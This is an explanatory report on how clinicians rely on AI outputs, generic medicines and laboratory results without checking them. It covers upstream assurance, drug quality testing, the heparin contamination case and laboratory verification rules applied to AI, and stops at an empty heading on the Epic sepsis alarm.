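# Assurance of AI-Generated Clinical Inputs That Professionals Rely On Without Independent Verification

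## Relying on an input without checking it

Doctors, nurses and pharmacists act on many inputs without repeating the work that produced them. Medicines and laboratory results are long-established examples. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now supply more, such as readings of scans, risk scores, answers to clinical questions, notes and even prescription renewals.

Hospital staff routinely rely on information that they would need more equipment, training or time to check. A pharmacist hands over a blood pressure tablet after reading the label on the box, but would need an assay laboratory to confirm what the tablet contains. A ward doctor starts treatment because of a potassium result of 6.1 millimoles per litre, high enough to threaten the heart's rhythm, but would need a second blood sample and an analyser to check it. An emergency doctor receives an AI reading of a head scan that found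 no sign of bleeding, but would need a radiologist's training to read the scan independently. Another doctor learns about a new patient from a one-page summary that a language model wrote from several hundred pages of records, which would take most of an afternoon to read.

The scan and the summary differ from the tablet in that the material behind them is on the same computer, so a professional could in principle check it. In practice, this helps less than it seems to. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that clinicians cannot review AI-written text as fast as systems produce it.

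### Terms

When such reliance is reasonable, *upstream assurance* justifies it. This is the evidence and oversight produced before an input reaches the professional. For a medicine, it includes the tests that the rules require of its manufacturer. A *point-of-use check* is one that the professional makes when acting, such as comparing the name on a wristband with the name on a chart. The *supplier* is the company that makes the medicine, test or AI system, and the *deploying organisation* is the hospital, clinic, laboratory or pharmacy that puts it into use.

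*Validation* means showing by test that a product does what its intended use requires. The *intended use* is the patients, task and setting for which the product has that evidence. The evidence does not apply outside those limits, even if the software still runs normally. Mingels (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, gives the example of INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. When researchers applied it to choosing a patient's first treatment, its recommendations were inadequate.

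*Local verification* is a deploying organisation's own test of whether the supplier's stated performance holds at its site, with its scanners and its patients. The idea comes from measurement, where instruments are calibrated and confirmed fit for purpose before they enter clinical practice. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) argues for holding clinical AI to an equivalent standard. The comparison with instruments suits a risk score well, because hospitals record whether the patient died or had the complication, and anyone can compare the prediction with that outcome. It suits a written summary less well, because a summary has no single true value to compare it with, and someone has to decide which omissions matter.

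An *opaque model* is one whose users, and often whose makers, cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Many image-reading systems are opaque. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs match known answers, and an engineer can print out every weight without finding anything that a doctor would recognise as a reason. A tester can still validate the model by feeding it scans with known diagnoses and counting the errors. Doctors likewise prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked.

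Professionals also rely on AI that has no upstream assurance for the use they make of it. Petersson and Holmén (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, analysed free-text answers from a survey of 357 physicians in the winter of 2023–24. Some described using unauthorised AI tools as they would a colleague, for a second opinion on a diagnosis or a rare case. European Union law requires AI tools for clinical purposes to pass a conformity assessment first, and general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT had not passed one. The free-text answers show what physicians used the tools for, but not how common this use was.

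### Three separate questions

Is the input reliable in general? Is it right for this patient? Could the professional tell if it were wrong? People often take a good answer to one of these as an answer to all of them, and the potassium result shows why that fails. The analyser may be excellent. But if red blood cells burst while a nurse was drawing the sample, potassium leaked out of them, and the analyser has accurately measured a sample that no longer represents the patient. A high reading in someone who looks well, with a normal heart tracing, may make the doctor suspicious. If the patient's true level is dangerously low, the same leak can lift the reading into the normal range, and then nothing about the number invites a second look. (Laboratories test samples for this kind of damage, which is upstream assurance doing what the ward doctor cannot.)

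Two figures usually describe the general reliability of a tool that sorts patients into positive and negative. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the tool clears. Suppose both are 90%, and 50 out of 1,000 people scanned have the disease. The tool flags 45 of the 50 and misses 5. It also clears 855 of the 950 healthy people and wrongly flags 95, so only 45 of its 140 flags, about a third, are correct. In a specialist clinic where 200 in 1,000 have the disease, the same tool flags 180 sick people and 80 healthy ones, so 69% of its flags are correct. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, but a flag is about twice as likely to be correct in the clinic, so a doctor should trust a flagged scan more there.

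Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead, a single number that summarises performance across every possible threshold for raising a flag, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One clinician Mingels interviewed objected that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is still not good if the balance of sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question at hand. A model with a high AUC can also do badly on some group of patients, because the AUC is an average over the whole population.

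A figure for overall accuracy can't show whether a model suits a particular patient. Another of the clinicians, shown a description of a model's training data, asked whether a model built on patients with stage N1 cancer, a grade of spread to the lymph nodes, would still suit a patient at stage N2. Even when the training population matches the patient, the clinician may know something about the patient that never entered the model. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, but overriding it may delay the treatment of a cancer and expose the doctor to a lawsuit.

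The endocrinologist can compare the output with an independent opinion. Many users have no such opinion, and even those who do may abandon it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output when other available information shows it to be wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in clinical decision support; experienced doctors also show it in experiments with planted errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes an active form, following wrong advice despite contrary evidence, from a passive form, failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The passive form is the concern with the head scan that came back clear.

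Different parties can answer the different questions. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) assigns some of the work to central bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and some to the hospital, and notes that much is left to the individual clinician. Toro-Tobon calls it a "fragile assumption" that this person can both care for patients and reliably catch the errors of complex software. According to researchers at Duke Health and Erasmus MC, whose commentary is summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, the clinician would need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. The emergency doctor with the head scan may have the authority but little of the other three.

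### What a check can consist of

"The doctor checked it" can describe three different acts. The most demanding, and the only one that reliably exposes an omission, is to compare the output with its source by reading the scan oneself or going through the record behind the summary. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes an AI scribe (software that drafts consultation notes) that omits the doctor's instruction to the patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The note reads well without that instruction, so although the doctor who held the conversation might notice the gap from memory, a colleague who opens the note a week later has no such memory to rely on.

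A professional can also check whether the stated reasons support the conclusion. This is easy with a risk calculator that adds points for age, blood pressure and smoking. With an opaque model, the professional may have only an explanation that separate software produces afterwards, such as a coloured patch over the part of the scan that most influenced the result. Critics object that these explanations only approximate how the model works. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation can help users understand how a system behaves and make clinician and AI together more accurate. Examining the reasons sometimes exposes a fault that accuracy figures hide. In one well-known case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because hospitals sent asthmatic patients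 straight to intensive care. If doctors had sent these patients home because of their low scores, some would have died.

The pharmacist also checks the name, drug, strength and expiry date to make sure the right product is going to the right patient. Similarly, a clinician using an AI tool can confirm that the scan belongs to this patient and that the patient falls within the tool's intended use. This takes seconds, but it doesn't show whether the tablet contains the stated dose or whether the AI's reading is correct, so its value depends entirely on earlier assurance of the product. Software could do part of this check. AI experts in Mingels's interviews proposed blocking predictions for patients outside a model's scope, or showing a warning. The clinicians disagreed among themselves, some because they expected to stop reading the warnings and others because they thought they should judge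 the scope themselves.

Professionals may also skip checks they are required to make. *Building a house without foundations?* (McLennan, Fiske and Celi, 2024) reports interviews with 59 intensive care professionals in 24 countries. In most of the fully digital units, regulation required staff to verify the automatically collected patient data at regular intervals, but participants said staff often confirmed large amounts of it without looking in detail.

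### What clinicians say they rely on

Two small interview studies asked clinicians directly what would justify using an AI tool, and the answers look at first as if they conflict.

In 2024, Simone Mingels interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands to find out what information clinicians need about AI decision support. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, November 2026) reanalyses the transcripts to examine how the participants dealt with trust and responsibility. Most of the clinicians said that they lacked the expertise or resources to assess an AI system themselves. "You won’t have to understand everything either," one of them said. These clinicians trusted the system's developers, expert review boards and internal regulatory bodies.

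The clinicians were not always sure what they were trusting. One doctor, who depended on the assurance and had thought about it more than most, complained that the European Medical Device Regulation has "no clinical validation step" and wished for something like the successive trial phases for medicines. The complaint was mistaken, because the regulation requires manufacturers to carry out a clinical evaluation, though not that fixed sequence of trials.

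Some of the clinicians had also devised their own tests. One described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the predicted response to treatment changed. Mingels and colleagues rightly treat this as a way to learn how a system behaves. However, the resulting prediction is for a hypothetical 70-year-old, and because the model was validated with true ages, its validation does not support applying that prediction to the real patient.

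In the other study, *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024) interviewed eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about AI reading of cardiotocography, the continuous trace of a baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions during labour. The system, OxSys, was still in development, and the interviews were part of the project building it. Most of the clinicians did not mind whether a company or a university had made the tool "as long as it works". Dlugatch and colleagues describe this as trusting *that* a tool performs, as opposed to trusting *in* its makers and their good intentions. But the clinicians wanted to judge the evidence of performance for themselves, and they asked about the size of the study population, the sensitivity and specificity for detecting a baby short of oxygen, and the margins of error. They also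 expected to carry the blame, and one obstetrician said that in court "you can’t say, ‘Oh the computer told me it’s okay.’"

The difference between the Dutch clinicians, who delegated, and the English ones, who wanted to inspect, is smaller than it first appears. The English group asked for access to the upstream evidence and said little about re-deriving each reading during labour. None of them had used the tool they were discussing. Many of the Dutch clinicians also wanted to see training data and performance figures, but said that they or their colleagues would not have time to read them. The English clinicians would probably face the same limit on a busy labour ward, though neither study tested this.

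Interviews on this scale can show that a view exists and what reasons people give for it, but not how many clinicians hold it. "Most" of eight people could be as few as five, and even in a random sample, five out of eight would be compatible with anything from about a quarter to nine-tenths of all clinicians. These samples were not random. Mingels recruited through professional networks and LinkedIn, 18 of the 26 clinicians she invited declined, and all who accepted worked in academic or specialist centres, so enthusiasts are probably over-represented. Small samples can also miss views entirely, and one held by a fifth of clinicians would be absent from about one in six random samples of eight. Dlugatch and colleagues gained some protection against this by interviewing until no new themes emerged, while the Dutch study stopped at a number fixed in advance. Both studies recorded what people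 said about relying on AI, which may differ from what they do in practice.

Other studies suggest that both attitudes exist elsewhere. Before ChatGPT's release, McLennan and colleagues interviewed intensive care staff, some of whom thought explanations were essential, while others would accept a black box that worked. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* reports that 22 professionals linked their trust to perceived accuracy, local validation, institutional endorsement and clear accountability. Norwegian respondents in *Is accuracy enough?* (Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues, 2026) had high trust in institutions and low trust in commercial AI companies, which contrasts with the English indifference to who made the tool.

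The clearest objection to relying on AI without checking it comes from acute care. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of the clinicians surveyed agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. One nurse reported 50% trust in AI and still worked through the reasoning each time. These responses are evidence of what makes clinicians comfortable with AI, but a survey of attitudes cannot establish whether understanding a system also helps them notice its mistakes.

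Doctors who rely on their hospital to vet AI tools depend on how well the hospital does that work. *The wild west of medicine*, an interview study of 22 practitioners with experience of governing AI in radiology in the United States and Britain, found that hospitals differed widely in their resources, their expertise and the responsibilities of their AI committees. Some clinicians did this governance work as volunteers. A doctor may therefore be relying on a well-staffed evaluation team or on a few colleagues who fit the work in around their patients.

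## Medicines that pharmacists dispense without testing

Pharmacists depend much less on their own hospital's vetting than doctors using AI do, because the law requires manufacturers to do most of the testing before a medicine goes on sale. Suppose the blood pressure tablet is generic metoprolol. About 15 million people take metoprolol for high blood pressure, chest pain or heart failure. Generics are copies of brand-name medicines that other companies may sell once the patent has run out, and they make up about 90% of prescriptions in the United States.

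### From ingredient to tablet

A chemical company makes the active ingredient and ships it in drums to the tablet manufacturer. Each batch comes with a *certificate of analysis*, the supplier's report of its own test results. The manufacturer may not use the ingredient until its quality control unit has released it. The US rule on this, 21 CFR 211.84, *Testing and approval or rejection of components*, dates from 1978.

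Paragraph (d) of the rule requires the manufacturer to run at least one test of its own to confirm that the drums contain metoprolol, using a test specific to that substance if one exists. For purity, strength and quality, it can either test the ingredient or accept the supplier's certificate. If it accepts the certificate, it must validate the supplier's results "at appropriate intervals", which the rule does not define. This typically means running the full set of tests on an occasional batch and comparing the results with the supplier's.

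In *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains why identity is treated differently. Someone may fill a drum with the wrong material, mislabel it, or swap its contents in a warehouse on the way. A supplier's good record makes mistakes at its plant less likely, but has no bearing on what happens after the drum leaves. The manufacturer must therefore sample the drums after delivery, and samples that the supplier drew before shipping generally don't count. The manufacturer can pool material from several drums only if it can show that the test would still detect one wrong drum.

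Certificates have failed to prevent fatal contamination. Diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol are toxic industrial solvents that suppliers sometimes substitute, by mistake or to save money, for the safe solvents in syrups. In 2022 and 2023, contaminated medicines caused deaths in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan. According to the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for fiscal year 2025, these deaths again showed that certificates alone are not enough for high-risk ingredients and that companies need to test each container themselves.

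The finished tablet needs its own evidence, which the FDA's *Protecting Patients & Consumers from Drug Quality Risks* describes. Before approval, a generic manufacturer typically makes trial batches of at least a tenth of commercial scale and shows that they pass every test in the specification. It must also show that the generic performs the same way as the brand-name medicine (*bioequivalence*). After approval, it scales up and validates the full-size process. It then tests a sample from every batch, since many of the tests destroy the tablet, and can sell only the batches that pass.

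The sample alone would be weak evidence. Suppose a manufacturer tests 30 tablets from a batch and all of them pass. If one tablet in ten were defective, this would happen only 4% of the time, so a defect rate that high is unlikely. But if one in a hundred were defective, all 30 would still pass 74% of the time. Laboratories also measure how much drug each tablet contains and how much the amounts vary, which tells them more than a pass or fail result would. Even so, much of the confidence in the untested tablets comes from evidence that the process mixes the powder evenly and presses every tablet alike. The FDA likewise says in its slides that nobody can test quality into a product after making it.

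### What the pharmacist checks

When the bottle reaches the pharmacy, the pharmacist compares its National Drug Code with the prescription. The code has 10 or 11 digits and identifies the company, the product (including its strength and form) and the package. The pharmacist also checks the expiry date, the dose, and whether the medicine is suitable given the patient's allergies and other medicines. Pharmacists make these checks even when the prescription comes from an AI system, as some renewals in Utah do.

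US law requires a pharmacy to quarantine a product that it has reason to believe is unfit and to investigate it with its trading partners. If the product proves illegitimate, the pharmacy must notify the FDA within 24 hours.

Pharmacists can act on a recall without being able to see the fault. In a recall letter to pharmacies, Ascend Laboratories listed thirty batches of atorvastatin, a cholesterol medicine, that had failed dissolution testing. The recall covered over 140,000 bottles (Fox Business, *Over 140,000 bottles of popular cholesterol drug recalled*). Tablets that dissolve badly may not release enough of the drug, but they look the same as good ones, so the pharmacist can only check the batch number on the bottle against the list. The letter was a reissue that added four batches, so anyone who had checked against the earlier version had to check again.

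None of these checks measures what the tablet contains. In a December 2022 letter to Valisure, the FDA noted that pharmacies do not have to do the release testing that manufacturers do. According to Pink Sheet's *Why The US FDA Did Not Appreciate Valisure’s Extra Measure Of Protection*, Valisure started in 2015 as a pharmacy that tested medicines before dispensing them. It sold the pharmacy business in 2021 and continued as a testing laboratory.

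The University of Kentucky's hospital also tests the medicines it buys. Since 2020, Robert Lodder, a chemist there, has screened hundreds of thousands of samples of injectable medicines with a spectrophotometer, which measures how a substance absorbs light. Properly made batches of the same drug should give similar readings. About 10% of roughly 350 drugs failed the initial screen. Lodder cleared some after a second look and reported 20 to the FDA. The programme costs less than 0.01% of the hospital pharmacy's drug budget. This kind of screen can show that a batch is unusual, but further work is needed to find out whether the difference matters to patients.

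### Tests of medicines already on sale

Manufacturers run most of the tests described so far on their own products, so it matters how often anyone else repeats them. In December 2025, ProPublica reported that the FDA had published fewer than 650 test results under its quality surveillance programme since 2018, about 94% of them passes. Between 2018 and 2024, the agency reported two tests of metoprolol and seven of bupropion, an antidepressant. By contrast, Indian and Chinese manufacturers that export to the European Union must use a laboratory there to test every batch before release.

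ProPublica had Valisure test 11 samples of generic metoprolol, bupropion and atorvastatin from readers, staff and Valisure. Most passed, but one version of metoprolol and one of bupropion dissolved more slowly than the brand-name medicine. The metoprolol, made by Teva, dissolved three times more slowly over six hours. Experts told ProPublica that patients might therefore not get enough of the drug when they need it, though a dissolution test does not measure the effect on patients.

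The bupropion that dissolved slowly came from Intas, an Indian manufacturer. In 2023 the FDA barred two Intas factories from exporting to the United States, partly because workers had manipulated testing records to hide bad results. The agency exempted the bupropion from the ban, a practice it uses to avoid shortages. It has since reported only one test of the drug, which passed. Intas said that its bupropion was safe and equivalent to the brand, and that it no longer makes it for the US market. The manipulation is a serious problem for a system that relies on manufacturers' own records, whatever the dissolution result meant for patients.

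A sample of 11 products is too small to estimate how common such faults are. The sample was not random, and even in a random sample, finding faults in two of 11 would be compatible with a rate anywhere from 2% to 52%.

In 2023, after its doctors worried that some generics were not working properly, the US Defense Department (now the Department of War) began funding a much larger project, in which the laboratory Valisure tests 42 essential medicines. *Independent Testing of DoW Essential Medicines* (Light, 2026) covers the first 21, for which Valisure had run 3,114 tests on 851 lots from 320 suppliers. An expert panel rates each supplier's version of a drug green, yellow or red based on its contaminant levels, its dose and how it dissolves. Valisure's co-founder testified to the Senate that, for 25 medicines, 72% of suppliers were green and 15% red (Clark-Joseph, 2026, *Poisoned Pills*).

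The testimony includes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article by Kevin Schulman and Arthur Kellermann with results for 13 medicines, some of which appear here.

| Medicine | Green | Yellow | Red | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacrolimus | 4 | 4 | 4 | Fast dissolution |
| Metoprolol | 11 | 5 | 2 | Slow dissolution |
| Bupropion | 17 | 4 | 5 | Fast dissolution |
| Atorvastatin | 11 | 3 | 5 | Lead, arsenic, lithium |
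| Magnesium sulfate | 7 | 0 | 0 | None |
| All 13 medicines | 166 | 27 | 35 | |

A red rating does not mean a product is illegal. According to Valisure's summary of the project, the scores are not intended to measure clinical effectiveness or compliance with FDA rules. So 15% of suppliers can be rated red even though about 94% of the FDA's tests are passes. The average supplier's rating is also based on fewer than three lots, which gives little idea of how much its batches vary.

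Tacrolimus, which stops transplant patients from rejecting an organ, provides the strongest support for the ratings. According to Light, the FDA received concerns about a generic version in 2012 and found in 2023, after clinical trials, that it was not bioequivalent to the brand. Valisure gave the same product a red rating within weeks, based on dissolution tests. But Valisure signed its agreement with the military in August 2023, so it may well have known the FDA's conclusion before it tested the capsules. The matching results are encouraging, but they don't show that the tests predicted the FDA's finding.

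### Valisure and the FDA

Valisure has a commercial interest in these findings. Light declares that he is an employee and part-owner of the company, and Clark-Joseph asked senators to support a bill that would build the project's quality measures into military purchasing. The same laboratory ran ProPublica's tests and the military's, so they corroborate each other less than two separate investigations would.

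The FDA has also criticised Valisure's testing. Its 2022 letter, sent after an inspection the year before, listed test methods that the company had not validated for the products it was testing. When one method found too much of a nitrosamine, a type of impurity that may cause cancer, Valisure re-tested the sample by another method and, if it passed, discarded the failing result without investigating it. This practice could hide bad products. The letter also described an error in reading a chart that could exaggerate impurities. *FDA chides Valisure for DSCSA, analytical testing issues* (Eglovitch, 2022) reports Valisure's answer that its tests were "only for informational and marketing purpose". In the military project, other laboratories repeat the tests on suspected reds, which protects suppliers against false alarms but doesn't catch bad products that Valisure's test missed.

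The FDA's and Valisure's results conflicted most directly over acne creams. In March 2024 Valisure asked the FDA to recall products containing benzoyl peroxide because it had found benzene, which can cause cancer (Turow, 2025, *FDA Contradicts Benzene Class Actions, Highlighting Risks of Third-Party Lab Testing*). The FDA then tested 95 such products, including every one it could still buy that outside laboratories had flagged. In March 2025 it reported elevated benzene in six. It also warned that unvalidated methods can greatly overstate contamination. On this evidence Valisure's alarm was too broad, but it led to the recall of contaminated products.

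The FDA's sampling is mostly reassuring. In 2025 it tested more than 160 cough, cold and allergy products for the two toxic glycols and found none above the safety limit. In a separate study of 189 aerosol products such as sunscreens, the highest benzene level was half the usual limit of 2 parts per million. A 2020 study of more than 250 difficult-to-make medicines found no failures. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that in the 2020 study, manufacturers whose tablets stayed most comfortably within the dissolution limits had submitted an average of 0.22 reports of dissolution problems, compared with 2.1 for the others. The margin by which a product passes is therefore informative too.

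Failure rates depend heavily on which products the FDA chooses to test. In fiscal year 2022, according to RAPS, 892 of 1,552 drug samples failed, or 57.5%, compared with 16% two years earlier. The FDA usually tests products that its experts or algorithms have singled out, so the 2022 figure does not mean that more than half of American medicines were bad that year. Random testing has not been a good use of resources, according to the agency's slides. If the selection works well, a 94% pass rate among suspect products suggests that the rest would pass even more often. ProPublica's finding that the FDA did not routinely test medicines from banned factories makes it harder to assume that the selection works well.

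Another claim in the slides, that no sampling strategy can represent a market of more than 140,000 products, is too strong. The precision of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the market, so 400 products would be enough to estimate a failure rate of about 6% to within two or three percentage points. Testing each product for every possible fault would be expensive, and the sample would miss most of the bad products. But it would show how well the system works overall, which inspections and targeted tests cannot.

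In June 2026, FDA officials defended the system in *Ensuring Quality and Access* (FDA, 2026), arguing that inspections and surveillance back up manufacturers' own tests and that anecdotes about bad generics can omit this context. In November, however, the agency announced that it would test more medicines, buying them from pharmacies and wholesalers. Roy (2026) reports in *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns* that the agency did not specify how many medicines it would test or how often.

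### An adulterant that passed

Frequent testing would not have been enough to stop the heparin contamination of 2008. Heparin prevents blood clots, and manufacturers extract it from pig intestines. Early that year, US health authorities received reports of sudden allergic-type reactions in dialysis patients, which led to recalls in the United States and then Europe. *A New Approach for Heparin Standardization* recounts that by June chemists had identified the main contaminant as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS). Because OSCS does not occur in nature, they concluded that someone had added it deliberately. Published counts of associated American deaths include 149 and 238.

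The adulterated heparin passed the tests required at the time. Those tests relied heavily on whether the material slowed clotting, and the contaminant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), also slows clotting. A manufacturer could therefore have tested every drum by the official method and still accepted the contaminated ones. *Quantitative Analysis of Impurities in Unfractionated Heparin of Bovine Origin* suggests that the lack of tests specific to heparin may have created the opportunity for adulteration.

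The bodies that set drug standards responded by changing the tests. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* describes two tests that became mandatory for confirming heparin's identity before any test of its potency. Nuclear magnetic resonance produces a pattern of peaks that reflects a molecule's structure, and missing or altered peaks can reveal a contaminant. Capillary electrophoresis separates OSCS from heparin because the two move differently in an electric field. The current US standard combines nuclear magnetic resonance with a form of liquid chromatography that also separates them.

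*Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* later compared crude and finished heparin and found that the adulteration took place in the initial steps of production. It recommends quality control at those steps as well.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The arrangement in 21 CFR 211.84 transfers fairly easily to AI. A hospital could accept a supplier's performance figures, confirm that it has received the version they apply to, and repeat some of the tests at intervals. Clinical laboratories already do something similar when they verify a new test's performance locally. The heparin case suggests that a hospital should also test the model on some cases it chooses itself, because a model can do well on a familiar set of test scans for reasons that won't hold elsewhere.

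Batch testing transfers less well to AI. A manufacturer can test some tablets to learn about the others because they are interchangeable. Copies of an AI model are also identical if the supplier has locked it, meaning that it no longer changes in use, and an engineer can confirm this in seconds by comparing files. But each output answers a different input, so the same model can be right about one patient's scan and wrong about the next. Many language models also add randomness when they write, so even a locked one may answer the same question in two ways.

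An average error rate can therefore mislead even when the supplier has measured it correctly. Suppose a model misreads 0.1% of ordinary scans but 20% of scans from patients with a metal implant. If 5% of the test patients have implants, the overall error rate is 1.1%. In a hospital where 30% of patients have them, the same software has an overall error rate of 6.1%. For a doctor looking at a scan with an implant, the relevant error rate is 20%, regardless of how many other patients have implants.

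This problem also arises with medicines, though at a different stage. Patients respond differently to the same dose, so companies run clinical trials and regulators approve a medicine for particular uses. Validating an AI model is more like running a clinical trial than chemically analysing a batch. The medicine a pharmacist dispenses has undergone both kinds of test, so a trial result still applies to a tablet made years later, provided the manufacturing process has not drifted.

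Updating a locked model is like changing a drug's manufacturing process. A manufacturer that changes its process after approval must first test the product and show that it still meets the specification. Software is easier to compare, because an engineer can run the old and new versions on the same scans. The results should be compared scan by scan, because two versions might each misread 20 scans out of 1,000 but not the same 20. Doctors who have learned where the old version goes wrong would then watch for the wrong errors. If someone later finds a fault, a hospital that recorded the version number with each output can find the affected patients, much as a pharmacy finds recalled bottles by their batch numbers.

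## Local checks of a supplier's claims in laboratories and for the Epic sepsis alarm

A hospital laboratory that buys a new potassium analyser must test it before any doctor sees a result, even though the manufacturer has already done so. In the United States, this duty comes from rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a federal law on testing material from the human body. The current text is in *Analytic Systems* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The rules exempt some simple tests but cover most of what a hospital's main laboratory does.

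### How a laboratory tests a test

Before a laboratory reports patients' results from a test system that the FDA has cleared or approved, Section 493.1253 requires it to show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy (how close readings are to the true value), precision (how closely repeated readings agree) and reportable range (the span of values over which readings are dependable). The laboratory must also confirm that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. COLA's *Verifying Performance Specifications* (2021), a primer from a laboratory accreditor, adds that a laboratory with several instruments that measure the same substance must verify each one.

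A laboratory that modifies a manufacturer's test must establish the test's performance itself, because the manufacturer's figures no longer apply. This includes finding the smallest amount the test can detect and the substances that interfere with it. A laboratory must do the same for tests it develops in-house. The laboratory's director is responsible for making sure that the verification is adequate, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the CLIA programme.

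An analyser that passes once can still go wrong later, as reagents age and parts wear. So on each day that the laboratory measures a substance in patients' samples, it must also measure at least two control materials with different concentrations of that substance. Staff must handle the controls like patients' samples and may not report patients' results until the control results are within set limits. At least every six months, and after major repairs, the laboratory must also check the analyser's readings at the bottom, middle and top of its range.

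Tighter control limits detect faults sooner but stop working analysers more often. If a laboratory stops reporting whenever either of its two daily controls falls more than three standard deviations from its usual value, a working analyser will fail this test on about two days a year. If the analyser starts to read two standard deviations too high, the controls will detect the fault on only 29% of days, so detection will take three or four days on average. Limits of two standard deviations would detect it on 75% of days, but would also stop a working analyser about once every eleven days.

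A laboratory's own controls cannot reveal an error that they share, such as a wrong value on the label of the control material. An outside organisation can detect such errors through *proficiency testing*, in which it sends the same samples to many laboratories without telling them the values and then compares their results.

Some checks depend on the patient. The laboratory must list results that suggest an immediate threat to life and, where appropriate, set out how staff report them, so a potassium of 6.1 may lead to a phone call to the ward. Many laboratories also compare a result with the patient's previous one. If yesterday's potassium was 4.2, a technician may check whether the sample was damaged or mislabelled. The doctor, who knows whether the patient has kidney disease, can ask for a repeat. This is informative because a fresh sample is unlikely to have the same damage, whereas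 running a locked AI model again on the same record would give the same answer.

### Pathologists apply the rules to AI

Pathologists run many of these laboratories, and they have started to apply the same approach to software that reads microscope slides. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) accredits more than 8,300 laboratories. *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology*, a concept paper for the College by Hanna, Olson and colleagues (2024), noted that no formal guidelines existed to help laboratories verify machine learning systems. Its proposed recommendations include how to choose test data, control changes to the software and check that staff can use it competently.

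The College's AI committee has since been writing an implementation guide, which it planned to submit to a journal in 2026. Albert (2025) reports in the College's magazine that laboratories need not wait for the guide but must fully validate an AI tool even if the FDA has authorised it. Nicholas Spies, a committee member at ARUP Laboratories, recommends validating these tools at least as rigorously as an ordinary laboratory test. He adds that an ordinary validation may not be enough to deal with unusual cases, bias and changes in the patient population.

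One of Albert's examples is a tool from Ibex Medical Analytics that rates prostate biopsies as having a high, medium or low probability of cancer. Before the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston used it, Harshwardhan Thaker chose 318 slides from the archives and personally confirmed each diagnosis. The slides included small cancers, rare forms and harmless tissue that resembles cancer. The tool rated 91% of the 104 cancerous slides as high probability and the rest as medium. It also rated two of the 214 benign slides as high probability.

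The hospital describes this as 100% sensitivity and 99% specificity, but the two figures use different cut-offs. If only a high rating counts as a flag, the tool had 91% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If a medium rating counts too, it found every cancer, but the article doesn't report how many benign slides were rated medium. Finding all 104 cancers is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. This evidence is acceptable for the hospital's current use, because a pathologist still examines every slide, but it would be weaker support for letting the software clear slides alone.

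The University of Pittsburgh runs daily controls on an AI tool that measures stained tissue, and checks this and other models monthly for changes from their original output. Matthew Hanna, who works there and chairs the College's AI committee, told Albert that there are arguments for and against a daily control. A control that uses a stored image can reveal a change in the software or its settings, but not in how the laboratory prepares slides. To detect that, staff would have to stain and scan a new control slide, which is closer to what CLIA requires for other tests.

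Newitt (2026) reports that the College has also revised the digital pathology section of its inspectors' checklist, partly to keep up with AI. The new edition, released in December 2025, requires each laboratory to validate or verify its digital pathology systems through its own studies, with the approval of the director or a qualified deputy.

The College of American Pathologists told the government in February 2026 that CLIA requires laboratory directors to assess AI systems before use. CMS moved in the opposite direction in July, when it proposed to pay for ten kinds of algorithmic analysis as software services instead of laboratory tests. It reasoned that analysing data from an earlier test is separate from examining human material, so a company that does only the analysis may not need CLIA certification. Discoveries in Health Policy's *CAP and CMS Go in Opposite Directions on Digital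 Pathology* (2026), a consultant's post that ChatGPT largely drafted, summarises the proposal and argues against it.

The distinction makes some sense for a formula that combines finished laboratory results, but less for software that reads an image of a patient's tissue, because poor staining or scanning can cause errors. Under the CMS proposal, a hospital laboratory would have to verify such software, while an outside company running the same software might not have to.

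CLIA does not explicitly mention AI, as ADLM's *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight* points out. ADLM, a professional association for laboratory medicine, wants Congress to add AI to the law. ADLM also wants suppliers to give laboratories enough data and technical access to verify an algorithm independently.

### The Epic sepsis alarm

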